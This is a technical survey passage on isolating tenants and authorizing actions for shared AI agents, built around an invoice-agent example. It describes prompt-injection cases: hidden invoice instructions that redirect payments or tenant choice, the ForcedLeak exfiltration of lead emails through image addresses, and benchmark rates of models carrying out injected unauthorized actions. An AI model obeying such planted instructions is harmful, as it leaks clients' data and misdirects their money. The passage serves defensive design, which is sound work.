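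Baig and colleagues' formal goal is that every row the agent returns belongs to some tenant in the requester's entitlement. Ben's total for the paper merchant meets this goal even though it mixes both firms' invoices. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that they confine reads to a credential's entitlement, and not necessarily to the one tenant a session concerns.

Removing the parameter could make matters worse for Ben. The deployed filter admits every tenant listed in the requester's token, so a tool with no firm argument would return North's and South's invoices together whenever Ben used it, even if the model made no mistake. The experiment avoided this by tying each session to one hotel, a stricter rule than the formal goal.

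When a tool must work on a single tenant, the design allows an earlier tool to list the entitled tenants and accept a selection, which the server validates. If the model calls that earlier tool, it still controls the tenant parameter. A hidden instruction in an invoice could make the agent select South, and every later query would pass the server's checks but run against the wrong firm's data.

The selection therefore belongs to Ben, or to software that knows his assignment. He could pick North from a menu beside the chat. The backend would check the choice against his entitlement, record it in the session and obtain a token limited to North. Writing w for the working tenant, the goal for that session becomes

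Reachable(session) = Rows(w), where w is in Ent(Ben).

An injection could still misuse North's data, but it could no longer bring in South's.

Alternatively, the accounting practice's job schedule could supply the tenant. This prevents a wrong click, but schedules go out of date, so Ben would need a way to override it. A typed message such as "now do South" should not be enough to switch tenants, because the model would have to interpret it. The agent can propose the switch, and the backend can then show Ben a button that the model cannot press. The switch should open a new session. Otherwise, North's figures would still be in the agent's context while it worked on South's accounts.

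Sometimes Ben will need both ledgers, for instance if the merchant offers the two firms a joint discount and both have asked him to work out the terms. He can then open a task that names both firms. Such a task should be an explicit exception, because its results contain data that neither firm's staff may see in full.

### What happens when code bypasses the filter

Once the backend has fixed the tenant, something must apply it to every query. The invoice agent's service account serves both firms, so the database connection doesn't identify the tenant. *MAP* (2026) points out that the connection may not identify the program that sent the query either, because several MCP servers can share one account.

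Baig and colleagues compare solutions inside the database with one in the application. The difference shows when a programmer makes a mistake:

| Where the filter sits | If a tool's query omits it | If code bypasses the usual path |
|---|---|---|
| Row-level security | The database applies it anyway | The database still filters, and returns nothing if no tenant is set |
| Restricted views | The view already contains it | The database refuses with an error |
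| Guarded query builder | The builder adds it | The code can read every tenant's rows |

Row-level security is a database feature that applies a filter to every query on a table. PostgreSQL and SQL Server have it. MySQL, which Fandaqah uses, does not, but a team can approximate it with views, which are stored queries that behave like tables. Each view includes the tenant filter, and the agent's account can read the views but not the tables behind them.

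The views depend on a session variable that holds the permitted tenants. MySQL cannot make this variable read-only, so an attacker who managed to run their own SQL on the connection could change it. SQL Server can lock the equivalent value for as long as the connection lasts. Baig and colleagues remark that a team's ability to contain a hijacked agent may therefore depend on a database choice made years earlier.

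A guarded query builder is an application module that constructs every query and always adds the tenant filter. It needs no change to the database. If a programmer passes it a hand-written SQL string, the program stops with an error, so programmers who use the builder can't forget the filter. But the builder's database account can still read every tenant's data, and so can any code that opens its own connection with that account.

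Fandaqah runs the builder, the weakest of the three, because changes to its production database require formal approval. Baig and colleagues tried the views only on a local copy. They analysed the server's source code and found no tool that reached the database without going through the builder. They also ran queries for one real user with access to several hotels, and no table returned a row that the user wasn't entitled to see. The code analysis holds only for the version they examined, so a team that relies on a builder should repeat it with every release.

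Agents that search documents need the same filter. A search engine ranks documents by relevance, so if Ana asks about payment terms for the paper merchant, the best match may be South's contract. *Securing the Agent*, by Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat (2026), requires each result to be both relevant to the query and permitted for the user. Without the permission test, their system returned another tenant's data in 98 to 100 percent of probes. Adding the test stopped the leakage. The result shows that relevance ranking alone gives no protection, but it doesn't measure how often real products leak, because the configuration without the test had no other safeguard.

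Testing permissions after the search can make the answers worse. If the search engine first picks the ten best matches and then drops South's, Ana may be left with two documents even though North has eight more that would have helped. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can apply the filter during the search. Their default policy compares a document's attributes with the user's, so Ben would still find both firms' contracts unless the policy also checked his working tenant.

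### Joins that cross tenants

Even a query with a correct tenant filter can return another tenant's data if it joins two tables. Suppose the ledger keeps one shared table of suppliers, and South entered the paper merchant first, with the private number of its contact there. Ana asks for North's invoices with supplier details:

```
SELECT i.amount, s.name, s.phone
FROM invoices i
LEFT JOIN suppliers s ON s.id = i.supplier_id
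WHERE i.firm = 'North'
```

The last line restricts the invoices to North, but nothing restricts the suppliers, so Ana receives the phone number that South recorded. Adding `AND s.firm = i.firm` to the join restricts the suppliers to North as well.

In Fandaqah's database, about two fifths of the relationships between tables crossed from one hotel to another at least once. In the worst relationship, 15.72 percent of rows crossed, because a returning guest's booking at one hotel could point to a record that a different hotel had created. Every crossing record that Baig and colleagues inspected contained a name and a phone number. Another relationship from the same table crossed in only about one row in 70,000, so the design alone did not show which relationships were risky. These numbers measure what an unscoped join would expose, but Baig and colleagues did not run one on the live data.

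Their builder adds the missing condition automatically, rejects tables that are not on an approved list, and logs every joined table. In an earlier version, programmers wrote joins as free text and the log recorded only the main table, so a leaking join would not have appeared in it.

The study hardly discusses what users lose when the gap is closed. With the extra condition, Ana sees North's invoice from the merchant but not the merchant's name, because the merchant's record belongs to South. A hotel likewise needs to know who its returning guest is. The provider would have to give each tenant its own copy of such records or decide which fields all tenants may share.

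Old rows may also have no tenant recorded, as was true of more than three quarters of the rows in one large table. The filter hides these rows from everyone, which is safe but makes totals wrong. If the invoice ledger had the same defect, the agent could tell Ana that North is owed a quarter of the true sum, without warning her that the figure is incomplete.

### The cost of filtering by a set of tenants

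Filtering by one tenant is usually fast because the database can use an index to go straight to that tenant's rows. Filtering is harder when an entitlement covers several tenants. The list of tenants has to come from the session, because the design is meant to keep each tool from writing the list into its own query. If the filter checks rows against that list in the obvious way, by calling a function on the tenant column, the database can't look up the function's result in its index and has to go through all the entries.

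On Fandaqah's largest indexed table, a query with this kind of filter took a median of 5.8 seconds with three hotels in scope. Baig and colleagues rewrote the filter to put the list in a small temporary table and join the data to it, which let the database use the index again. The query then took 0.1 seconds, a 57-fold speedup. This rewrite requires an index on the tenant column, which about a fifth of the approved tables lacked.

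It also requires views, so the deployed builder can't use it. The builder writes the list into each query itself, which works well until the list gets long:

| Hotels in scope | Guarded builder | Restricted views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 s | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 10 | 1.1 s | 0.9 s |
| 15 | 10.0 s | not measured |
| 20 | 10.1 s | 1.5 s |

Somewhere between 10 and 15 hotels, the database stops using the tenant index and switches to a much slower plan. Baig and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an index covering both the tenant and the marker for deleted records, but they could not test this because their copy of the database was read-only. If they are right, the incomplete index causes most of the slowdown that appears to come from isolation. Opening a fresh connection for each request, so that none carries over another person's scope, added another 0.6 seconds, though part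 of that came from the network route used in the tests.

Limiting Ben to one working tenant would avoid the long lists. Querying a single hotel through views was the fastest case in the table, but with the builder, querying one hotel was slower than querying ten because the database chose yet another plan. A team therefore can't assume that a narrower scope will be faster.

All the database figures come from one company's system, measured over three days on a copy that was also serving live traffic. Baig and colleagues withhold the size of the database and did not compare their design with a competing one on the same data. They expect the mechanisms to carry over to other systems, but not the 15.72 percent figure or the threshold between 10 and 15 tenants. The ledger's provider would have to count the crossing rows in its own tables and time the queries of the accountants with the most clients.

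## Authorizing each action and each recipient

A tenant filter limits which rows a query can return, but it doesn't control whether the agent may pay a supplier or who may see the rows afterwards. To control these, the system must check each action with its actual arguments, and everyone who will receive the result.

### Offering a tool and allowing a call

Developers choose an agent's tools when they build it. If the invoice agent has a `pay_supplier` tool, the model can propose a payment at any time and fill in the account and the amount. Per-call authorization separately checks, outside the model, whether this requester may send this amount to this account.

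In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) looked for such a check in three toolkits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit traced each tool call through fixed versions of the public source code, from the model's output to the function that executes it. None of the three checked the argument values against a policy by default. LangChain and LlamaIndex find the tool by name and run it with the model's arguments, checking at most their format, so an attacker's account number would pass. Stripe's toolkit restricts the kinds of operation an agent may perform, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

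To confirm the gap, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain executed the call against a mock payment system.

The claim is deliberately limited to defaults in public code, to which developers can add their own checks. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server or include attacks on any live service, and its findings are not a claim that any of the products is vulnerable. Dantuluri and Sundi's tests of LangGraph's default settings support the finding, so it seems solid for at least that framework.

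The missing check matters more with some models than others. In a companion benchmark by the same researcher, injected text presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60 percent of trials, and fifteen flagship models in 19 percent. One person wrote the scenarios, and the rates varied widely within both groups. But companies tend to use cheaper models for the kind of high-volume work that an invoice agent does.

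### Ana's payment in ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program between the model and its tools that checks each proposed call against a policy. The operator writes the policy in advance, and no part of it may come from a model, because text that corrupts the call could otherwise corrupt the policy too.

Suppose North lets Ana pay suppliers, and she asks the agent to pay the paper merchant's latest bill. The model proposes this call:

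```
pay_supplier(account = "merchant-01", amount = 2400)
```

ScopeGate takes it through five stages:

1. **Scope.** The policy lists `pay_supplier`, so the check continues. ScopeGate refuses any tool that the policy doesn't list.
2. **Authorization.** The account is on the allowlist for this argument. If a hidden line in the invoice had made the model write a fraudster's account, ScopeGate would refuse the call here.
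3. **Money ceiling.** The amount is an ordinary number between zero and the operator's limit, say 5,000.
4. **Idempotency.** Trusted software has supplied an idempotency key, a unique label by which a payment service can recognise a repeated request. ScopeGate checks only that the key is present, so the payment service still has to reject the repeat.
5. **Default deny.** The call has passed every stage, so ScopeGate allows it. A failure at any stage, or an error in the program, leads to a refusal.

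ScopeGate refused all 48 test calls designed to get past these stages, for instance with disguised characters in an account name. The same tests had earlier exposed a bug in a prototype, which accepted "not a number" as an amount. In an adaptive run, an attacking model made 40 attempts and received the reason for each refusal before trying again. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, along with nine malformed attempts and two harmless calls. In a separate control, ScopeGate refused none of 10 harmless calls.

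These aren't random samples. If they were, the true failure rates could still be as high as about 7 percent for the 48 calls, 12 percent for the 29 and 28 percent for the 10, at 95 percent confidence. ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call, and its author chose all 48 calls, so they show only that it handles those cases. The adaptive run covers one attacking model with a small budget. The test of 10 legitimate payments matters most to users but gives the weakest evidence, because a gate that wrongly refused one in five such payments would still pass about one time in nine. Payments to North's new suppliers, and to existing suppliers that change banks, will fail until someone updates the list.

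### A rule for a shared agent

Mellafe Zuvic defines per-call authorization as depending on the principal and the session. But the published algorithm looks up each allowlist by tool and argument alone, and uses only the idempotency key from the session. If North and South share one policy, its list of accounts has to include both firms' suppliers. While the agent is working for Ana, a poisoned invoice could then make it pay South's courier with North's money, and the call would pass all five stages.

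The algorithm would let the operator load a separate policy for each firm. That would protect North's money from South's courier, but it wouldn't distinguish Ana from a trainee at North who may only read the ledger. Checking arguments one at a time leaves another gap. If the tool also has an argument for the source account, North's account and South's courier may each be on a list even though nobody should combine them.

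A rule for a shared agent therefore needs six inputs: the requester r, the working tenant w, the agent a, the action f, the resource o and the complete set of arguments x. It allows a call only if all five of these conditions hold:

```
1. w ∈ Ent(r)              r is entitled to tenant w
2. tenant(o) = w           the resource belongs to w
3. r may cause f on o
4. a may perform f on o
5. x ∈ Args(r, w, f, o)    these arguments are allowed together
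```

The verified session supplies r, w and a. The model's call supplies only f, o and x. Here are two payments that the agent might propose for Ana, both from North's bank account:

| Condition | 2,400 to the paper merchant | 2,400 to South's courier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana is entitled to North | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The bank account is North's | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Ana may make payments from it | Yes | Yes |
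| 4. The agent may make payments from it | Yes | Yes |
| 5. North allows Ana this payee and amount | Yes | No |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse |

The rule also stops Ben's query for everything outstanding with the merchant. He is entitled to South's ledger, but it doesn't belong to North, his working tenant, so the second condition fails.

The rule judges one call at a time, so an injected instruction could get around it by making the agent split a large payment into several small ones. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting such cumulative effects one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. A partial solution is to track the number and total value of payments over a period, and to refuse or escalate any payment that would push either over its limit.

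An agent may also make a permitted call that nobody requested, as when a hidden instruction makes it email one customer what the others owe. In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, the security engineer Nik Kale suggests that software other than the model should sign a record of the user's request and the operation it calls for. Each tool would then compare this record with the call it receives. The signing software would have to work out the operation from Ana's sentence, which is as hard as deriving the scope of a delegated token from it. Kale also suggests an approach that is easier to build, in which the agent may only draft a high-impact change and a separate step has to confirm it.

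### Approving one exact action

The confirming step is often a person's approval. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that then takes place.

Suppose North's finance director must approve any payment above 1,000. When the agent proposes to pay the paper merchant 2,400, a gateway outside the agent's control stores the call and shows it to the director. It then records who approved it, the exact arguments, the tenant and an expiry time. Each of these must stay fixed after the approval:

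| What can change | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Approver | The agent's software records Ana's own "yes" as the director's |
| Arguments | The director approves 2,400 for the merchant, and the agent pays 24,000 or uses a different account |
| Tenant | The merchant supplies both firms, so the payee and amount still match, but the money leaves South's account |
| Expiry time | The agent uses the approval a month later, after North has cancelled the order |

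The approval must also work only once, because otherwise the agent could pay the same bill twice before it expires.

Kodathala and colleagues built such a gateway, ASU. It converts each call into a fixed description that includes the principal, session, agent, arguments and expiry time. The approver's phone signs a hash of this description with a passkey, a cryptographic key held on the device. When the agent returns for the result, ASU executes the stored call, but refuses if the agent sends different arguments. The description has no field for the tenant, so a shared deployment would have to add one.

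Many existing tools don't do this. In an audit of ten systems for running agents, Kodathala and colleagues were able to test whether eight approval mechanisms kept an action from changing after approval. Three did, and a fourth did unless someone could write to its stored sessions. In the other four, including LangGraph's, the action could still change before it ran. Five mechanisms would run an approved action twice if someone restored an earlier state of the task. As in the framework audit, these findings describe default behavior, and careful developers can close several of the gaps.

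A fixed record is little help if the approver sees a misleading description. In one test, an agent added a hidden recipient to an email and left that person out of its summary. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all accepted the email based on the summary. When they saw a card that trusted code had generated from the actual call, all fifteen refused. Across all tests with these models, the card raised the share of attacks caught from 30 to 98 percent. It also made the models refuse 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

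The study had no human participants, so it can't show how carefully a finance director reads such a card. Even with ASU's limits, the simulated approver gave in to a flood of requests 45 to 60 percent of the time. Asking for approval less often therefore improves security as well as convenience, but the software needs another way to recognise safe actions.

### Values that carry their origin and readers

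In information-flow control, the software labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as the agent combines data, and checks them before the agent acts. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, apply this to agents.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models. The first sees the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program of tool calls (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). The second reads outside content, such as a supplier's email, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the sources of each value, and checks a policy before every call. A hidden instruction in the email could distort a summary, but it couldn't add a payment to the program. The policy can also stop the program from emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

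FIDES comes from Microsoft. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value two labels, one for whether its origin is trusted and one for the set of people who may read it. A value made from several others is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. For the merchant's bills, this means:

```
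North's ledger:   {Ana, Ben}
South's ledger:   {Ben, Carla}
Combined total:   {Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Carla} = {Ben}
```

The combined total from Ben's query could therefore not go into North's accounts, because Ana reads those.

The planning model in FIDES receives placeholders instead of untrusted text and can pass them to tools without reading the text they replace. To get information from an email, it can query a separate model that has no tools, and the software can restrict that model's answer to yes or no. FIDES's policies allow the agent to take a consequential action only if trusted material alone led to it, and to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

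A team can enforce only the first policy, assuming that a trusted user who asks for a disclosure wants it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let an agent send data if either policy holds. That works for an agent with one user. But if Ben asks the shared agent to send Ana the combined total, his request is genuine, yet he has no right to release South's figures. An agent that serves several parties therefore has to apply the recipient policy no matter who is asking.

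Labels also don't capture what an action reveals indirectly. If the agent emails Ana only when South is late with a payment, she can infer from any email that South is late, whatever the text says. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because preventing such leaks would block too much ordinary work.

### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with malicious instructions planted in emails, files and web pages. With the model GPT-4o, an undefended agent carried out 152 of the planted instructions. FIDES carried out none, but it also completed fewer ordinary tasks when no attack was present:

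| Tasks | Undefended agent | FIDES with its policies |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 48% |

It still completed 8 percent more tasks on average than a simple agent under policy checks, and 16 percent more with o1, a stronger model.

Accounts differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks "while maintaining comparable task performance". Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom helped build FIDES, report that such designs lose up to 30 percent of tasks. They also consider the usual comparison unfair, because it counts every blocked action as a failure, whereas a company using an undefended agent would have people approve the same actions. Their own agent has access to the policies while it plans. Without any human approvals,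 it completed up to 9 percent more tasks than FIDES, and it reduced the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Peters-Gill and colleagues later tested CaMeL with five models and several cooperating agents, using 949 attacks per model. The average success rate fell from 12.9 percent without CaMeL to 0.2 percent with it. In every remaining success, one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another, which treated them as a trusted user's request. When the researchers made the agents pass such text separately from instructions, no attack succeeded. Zero successes in 949 trials puts the true success rate for this kind of attack below about 0.4 percent, a far tighter limit than 48 trials can give.

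On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Better models seem to reduce this loss without eliminating it. The experiments ran without any policy on who may read what, so although they show that CaMeL resists hijacking, they don't test whether it keeps data from the wrong recipients.

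The designs can also differ greatly in how many tokens they use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it called the planning model again at every step.

### Everyone in the channel

Permission to read an item doesn't include permission to post it. Ana may read North's unpaid invoices, but if she asks the agent for them in the channel that North and South share, Carla will see the answer. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) points out that agents usually check the permissions of the person whose credentials they use and ignore the other people present.

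Let V be everyone who can see the conversation and Readers(i) everyone who may read item i. The agent may post the item only if

V ⊆ Readers(i),

that is, if every one of those people is entitled to it. For the two firms, the rule gives these results:

| Item | Permitted readers | Channel with Ana, Ben and Carla | Channel with Ana and Ben | Private reply to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North's unpaid invoices | Ana, Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
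| South's unpaid invoices | Ben, Carla | No | No | No |
| Both firms' total with the merchant | Ben | No | No | No |
| Joint delivery schedule | Ana, Ben, Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a private chat with Ben, the rule would allow all four items, but the agent would still need the separate check on his working tenant.

Kolhe, who works on agent security at the sign-in company Okta, would work out the shared permissions before the agent retrieves anything and give it a credential limited to them, so that it never holds data that someone present may not see. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) applies a similar rule to facts an agent remembers from earlier conversations. In 79 synthetic test scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the text assembled for the model. As Liu acknowledges, that result follows from the rule, so the tests mainly show that the program implements it correctly.

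**Private replies.** Under this rule, removing people from a group never reduces what the rest can see, so when the agent can't answer Ana in the channel, it can answer her privately. It should do so in a separate session, to keep North's invoices out of the channel's context. The refusal it leaves in the channel can also leak information. *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for agents with several users, forbids refusals that name the person who does have access, since this reveals part of the access list.

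Removing forbidden details from a finished answer is unreliable. Liu objects that the model has already read them by then. That alone harms nobody, but the model may express the same information in words that a filter doesn't recognise. For example, a filter that deletes amounts would miss "North usually pays late". Ordinary code can remove the details before the model reads the data, for example by returning only "paid" or "unpaid". North then has to decide who may read the shorter version.

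**Changing membership.** Someone may join the channel while the agent is working, so the software has to check the members immediately before posting. If new members can read old messages, even a correct check covers only the people who are members at that time. For sensitive items, the agent can post a link to the ledger, which checks each person who opens it. Removing a member doesn't delete the copies they have already downloaded. *AuthorityLens* (2026), which defines correct outcomes for agents' tasks, counts a removal as complete when the person can't make new reads, even if they still have those copies.

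All this assumes that the chat service correctly identifies the chat's members. If the member list is missing or contradictory, Liu's system assumes that anyone might be present and uses only public information.

### The Agentforce disclosure

A recipient can be a web address as well as a person in a channel. The security company Noma found a way to make Salesforce's AI agents send customer data to an outside web address. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak, reported it on 28 July 2025 and rated its severity 9.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025). The flaw affected companies that used both Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, and Web-to-Lead, a form through which potential customers submit their details.

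An attacker could hide instructions in the form, and Salesforce would store them with the customer record. When an employee later asked the agent about that record, the agent also followed the hidden instructions. Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that these instructions told the agent to collect potential customers' email addresses and put them into the web address of an image. Displaying the image would send the email addresses to whoever ran the image's server.

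The employee was allowed to read the addresses, so an access check on the employee would pass. Salesforce restricted the sites from which its pages could load images, so Kolhe's conclusion that nobody checked the destination isn't quite right. The check compared the destination with a list of trusted domain names, but one of those names had expired, and anyone could buy it for five dollars.

Kolhe writes that attackers bought the domain. The other accounts describe a demonstration by researchers, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* mentions only a domain that attackers "could have exploited". Salesforce secured the domain again and told Salesforce Ben, a news site about its products, that it had released patches to stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

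Under the rule on recipients, V has to include the operator of every server that a message will contact, and the software has to confirm regularly who each operator is. The simplest defence for the invoice agent is not to load outside images in its answers.

### Large channels

The rule may make agents useless in large channels, because one person without access blocks an item for everyone. If 95 percent of a company's staff may read an item, and a channel has 50 members picked at random, the chance that all of them may read it is about 8 percent. The chance is higher in real channels because their members tend to have similar access, but in a company-wide channel an agent may be able to share little beyond public information.

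Relaxing the rule would let some members see data they have no right to, which it exists to prevent. Liu accepts the lost answers for this reason. Much of the loss is avoidable, because an agent that can't answer in the channel can still reply privately, post a link or use a tool that returns less detail.

Some useful disclosures will still break the rule, and blocking all of them keeps agents from completing some tasks. *Flowsh* (2026) applies information-flow control to an agent's command line. The agent completed 88.2 percent of the office-style tasks when people could approve exceptions and 58.8 percent when they couldn't. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that rearranging a system's agents recovers only part of such losses. However, the evidence on approvals rests on optimistic assumptions. *SPIDES* (2026), a similar design for browser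 agents, blocked every attack in its tests, but its evaluation assumed a person who always tells safe requests from unsafe ones.

In a shared deployment, the approver must also have the right to release the data. Ana's finance director can approve showing North's invoices to Carla, but Ben, who may read South's figures, can't release them to Ana. A total that combines both ledgers needs one approval from each firm. Each approval should fix the list of recipients along with the action's other arguments, so if another person joins the channel before the agent posts, the agent has to ask again.

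## Keeping memory, caches and session state with their owners

Checks on actions and recipients protect Ana's data while the agent works for her. Afterwards, the agent's software still holds her messages, her query results and any notes the agent made, and the next request may come from Carla. If the software has not recorded that this data is Ana's, the agent can give it to Carla without calling the ledger, so none of the ledger's checks will run.

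### Seven places where data persists

| Store | What should identify the owner | What can happen if part of it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Tenant, conversation, and sender of each message | No tenant: North's figures remain in context when Ben turns to South's books |
| Long-term memory | Tenant, author and permitted readers | No readers: a trainee's question retrieves the finance director's note |
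| Search index | Tenant and permitted readers, on every passage | No tenant: a passage from South's contract answers Ana's question |
| Cached tool results | Tenant, user, tool and all arguments | No user: a trainee receives the list that the agent fetched for Ana |
| State handle | Tenant, verified user and handle | No user: anyone with the handle can open Ana's draft |
| Database connection | Requester and working tenant, set again for each request | No reset: Carla's query runs with Ana's scope |
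| Working files | Tenant, user and task, as a separate directory | No user: the agent attaches Carla's `report.csv` to Ana's email |

An incomplete key rarely causes an error. Instead, as with stored OAuth tokens, two people's entries become indistinguishable, and the software returns one of them.

Often a system has a full access check, but one route to the data skips it. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, their own memory service for groups of agents. MemClaw kept tenants apart everywhere, but when an agent fetched an entry directly by its ID, the service checked only the tenant, so the agent could read entries meant for other agents of the same tenant. The gateway had correctly identified the calling agent, but the code behind it did not use that identity. The operator fixed this during the study. *Structured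 Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) describes a similar fault in another product, AgentMemory, which failed a test of isolation between users. A later bug report traced a missing filter to a search function shared by several features.

*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, fixes this by putting the owner and the entry's ID into the same database query. If either is wrong, the query changes nothing and the caller gets the same reply in both cases, so a stranger can't use the error message to find out which IDs exist.

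### State handles in MCP

Until July 2026, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server could give each client a session ID, which the client returned in a header. That month's revision of the protocol removed these sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls now creates a handle, such as a shopping cart's ID, and the model passes it back as an ordinary tool argument. Because the model can read and write the handle, it may repeat it in an answer, or it may pass someone else's handle that injected text supplied.

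Suppose Ana is preparing a batch of payment reminders, and the tool server stores her draft under the handle `b7k2`. The agent mentions the handle in the channel that North and South share, and Carla uses it in a request of her own:

```
Draft stored under the handle alone
  Carla sends b7k2  ->  server looks up "b7k2"        ->  Ana's draft

Draft stored under user and handle
  Carla sends b7k2  ->  server looks up "carla:b7k2"  ->  nothing; refuse
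  Ana sends b7k2    ->  server looks up "ana:b7k2"    ->  Ana's draft
```

In the second design, Carla gains nothing by knowing the handle. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends the combined key, with the user taken from the verified token, and random handles that nobody can guess, so a real handle would be much longer than `b7k2`. Giving handles an expiry date reduces the risk further.

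The combined key works only if the token identifies the person. If the agent calls the server with its service account's token, the verified user is always the invoice agent. Both women's requests then use the key `invoice-agent:b7k2`, so Carla gets the draft. For Ben, the key also needs to include the tenant he is working in. Otherwise, a handle from his work on North will still open North's draft after he has switched to South.

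### Public and private caches

The same revision added two required fields to certain results. `ttlMs` is the number of milliseconds for which a client can treat the result as fresh. `cacheScope` controls whether shared intermediaries, such as a gateway between many clients and one server, may store the result. With "public", a gateway can keep one copy for everybody, which suits a list of tools that is the same for all users, but North's contracts need "private".

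The requirement covers lists of tools, prompts and resources, and the contents of resources, but not the results of tool calls. A team that caches tool results has to design its own cache key. With the tenant argument removed, as advised, requests from Ana and Carla now produce the same call, `list_invoices("overdue", 50)`. A cache that looks up results by tool and arguments alone would return North's invoices to Carla. The key must therefore also include the tenant and the user, both taken from the verified session.

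The "private" setting also does not separate the users of a shared agent. The agent's backend is a single client to the MCP server, so it could obey the setting and still give one user's results to another. A user may also lose access to a result before the cached copy expires. If North revokes Ana's access at 9:05, a copy with an hour left is still fresh at 10:00, so the backend has to check her access before it uses the copy.

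### Database connections that keep the last requester's scope

Opening a database connection takes time, so programs usually keep a pool of open connections and lend one to each request. Some designs that filter rows inside the database store the list of permitted tenants in a variable attached to the connection. Ana's request sets this variable to North and returns the connection to the pool. If Carla's request then borrows that connection and the software fails to set the variable, she reads North's rows. Baig and colleagues note that in such a case every line of SQL is correct and the audit trail shows nothing wrong.

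Baig and colleagues' hotel system avoids this by opening a new connection for every request. They first called the added time negligible, but withdrew the claim after measuring it. The median was 638 ms per request, with 512 ms spent connecting and logging in and 126 ms setting the scope and a time limit. A typical query took only 30 ms. The tests reached the database through a VPN, an encrypted link between networks, and a server next to the database would connect much faster, so they treat 638 ms as an upper bound for that route.

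The alternative is to keep the pool and reset the scope each time a request borrows a connection. By their figures, this would save the 512 ms but still take about 126 ms. They did not build it because a faulty reset would cause the same silent leak, but they now think that decision is worth reconsidering. Resetting when a connection is borrowed is safer than resetting when it is returned, because a request that crashes may never run its clean-up code.

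Resetting the scope does not remove data left in the connection. The blog post *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a 2023 ChatGPT incident in which a user's cancelled request left an unread reply in a pooled connection to a cache, and the next request to use that connection received it. Names, billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers leaked for nine hours. After an interrupted request, the software should close the connection rather than return it to the pool.

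### Accidental contamination through shared memory

Many agents save notes from past work and retrieve the relevant ones for later requests. In a team, notes from one person's work can affect a colleague's answers even if both are allowed to read everything involved. Suppose that for one report, Ben tells the agent to count invoices as overdue only after sixty days. If the agent stores this as a general rule, Ana's next list of overdue invoices will be too short, and she will have no reason to suspect it.

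Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, measured this effect. They wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for one user and wrong for another, such as reading "last year" as the past twelve months. An agent first served a user who introduced the convention, then a second user with a related task that it had solved correctly without the convention in its shared memory or conversation. They tested a medical-records agent on two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, and an assistant in a simulated Slack workspace, all using GPT-4o. They also tried a "sanitizer", a model that removes personal conventions from each interaction before the agent stores it. The figures are the share of the second user's runs in which the convention changed the result:

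| Setting | Unfiltered shared state | With the sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |
| eICU | 71% | 33% |
| MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |

The sanitizer worked well on conversation, but the medical agent also stored the code it had written. The sanitizer cleaned the description but left the convention in the code. On eICU without the sanitizer, 98 percent of the failures were wrong answers rather than visible errors.

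These rates show that access control alone is not enough. The second user may have been allowed to read the note, but the first user's instruction should not have governed the second user's request. The rates don't estimate how often contamination happens in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues chose conventions that would cause errors and followed each with a related task.

### Another user's password

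The consequences are worse if the note contains a login. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) put all 763 past logins of the 99 users in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, into one memory. For 84.7 percent of the apps that a task required, the five notes retrieved for the agent included another user's credential. The rate ranged from 29 to nearly 100 percent across 54 ways of storing and searching the notes. Only a separate store for each user removed the exposure.

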